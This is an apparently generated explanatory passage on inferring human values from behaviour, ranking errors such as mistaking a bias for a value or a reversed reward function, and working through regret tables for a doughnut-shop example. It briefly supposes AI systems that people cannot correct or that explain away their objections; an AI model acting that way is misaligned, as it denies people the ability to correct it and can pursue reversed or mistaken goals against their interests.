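| A bias taken for a value | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| A false belief taken for a value | 1 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| A value taken for a bias | 5 | 3 | 15 | 15,000 |
| A reversed reward function | 10 | 1 | 10 | 30,000 |

When people can correct the system, the mistakes they are slowest to object to do the most harm. Indulging a bias is the most harmful, because the person may not object even when she knows about it. Acting on a false belief is next, since it can continue until she learns the truth. Mistakes that provoke immediate protest do the least harm. When people can't correct the system, or it explains away their objections, the order is almost the opposite. A reversed reward function is then the worst mistake, followed by suppressing what someone values.

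This ordering is based on harm as measured by the person's own values, and it leaves out other people. It also depends on the daily losses being roughly in these proportions, but a false belief about a serious illness could do more harm in a week than eating doughnuts does in a lifetime. Finally, it depends on people noticing when a system blocks them, and they may not notice if the system just never shows them an option.

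The table also leaves out how likely each mistake is. Systems that assume noisy rationality treat every regular habit as a preference, so they will often mistake biases for values. They will mistake values for biases more often when a developer has given them a list of biases to look for. For assistants that people can switch off, likelihood is therefore another reason to put feeding biases first. Complete reversal is the least likely mistake, but it deserves attention in any system that could prevent people from correcting it.

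### What to do when splits disagree

An assistant that considers several splits can compare what each one implies before it acts. In the doughnut shop example, a visit is worth 1.39 to the man if he values doughnuts (the figure noisy rationality implies) and −1 if he is only tempted. Suppose that asking him each morning what he wants for the evening annoys him, with a value of −0.05, and that his answer is right.

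| What the assistant does | Value if he likes doughnuts | Value if he is tempted | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has doughnuts delivered every evening | 1.39 | −1 | 1 |
| Keeps him away from the shop | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Leaves him alone | 1.11 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Asks in the morning and follows his answer | 1.34 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Asking is by far the safest choice. If the assistant can't ask, leaving him alone is less risky than either confident action. The calculation relies on the normative assumption that what he says in the morning reflects his values better than what he does in the evening. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people act very unreliably, asking them to compare two options reveals more than watching them demonstrate what they want.

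The assistant shouldn't simply maximise the average value over all the splits it considers possible. The argument about overriding someone with an easily satisfied goal relies on such an average, in which a split with a probability of 1% outweighs the rest because so much value is possible under it. One remedy is to rescale each reward function so that the best attainable life has the same value under all of them. If that maximum is 10, overriding the woman has an average value of 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 9.5, less than the 10 she already has. Rescaling is also a normative assumption, since it rules out the possibility that much more is at stake under one split than under another.

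The assistant should also be more careful with actions it can't reverse, even when one split is clearly the most probable. It can deliver a box of doughnuts tonight and learn from the man's reaction tomorrow, but if it sells his house, his reaction will come too late to reverse the sale. Skalse and Abate similarly recommend combining IRL with other sources of data and using planning methods that allow for errors in the inferred reward function.

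Comparing splits doesn't help if they all share the same mistake. Noisy rationality with α = 0.1 and with α = 1 both imply that the man values doughnuts, so an assistant that compared only those two might order some because they agree. Before it acts on agreement, it needs to include at least one split in which the habit is a mistake and one in which it is a value.
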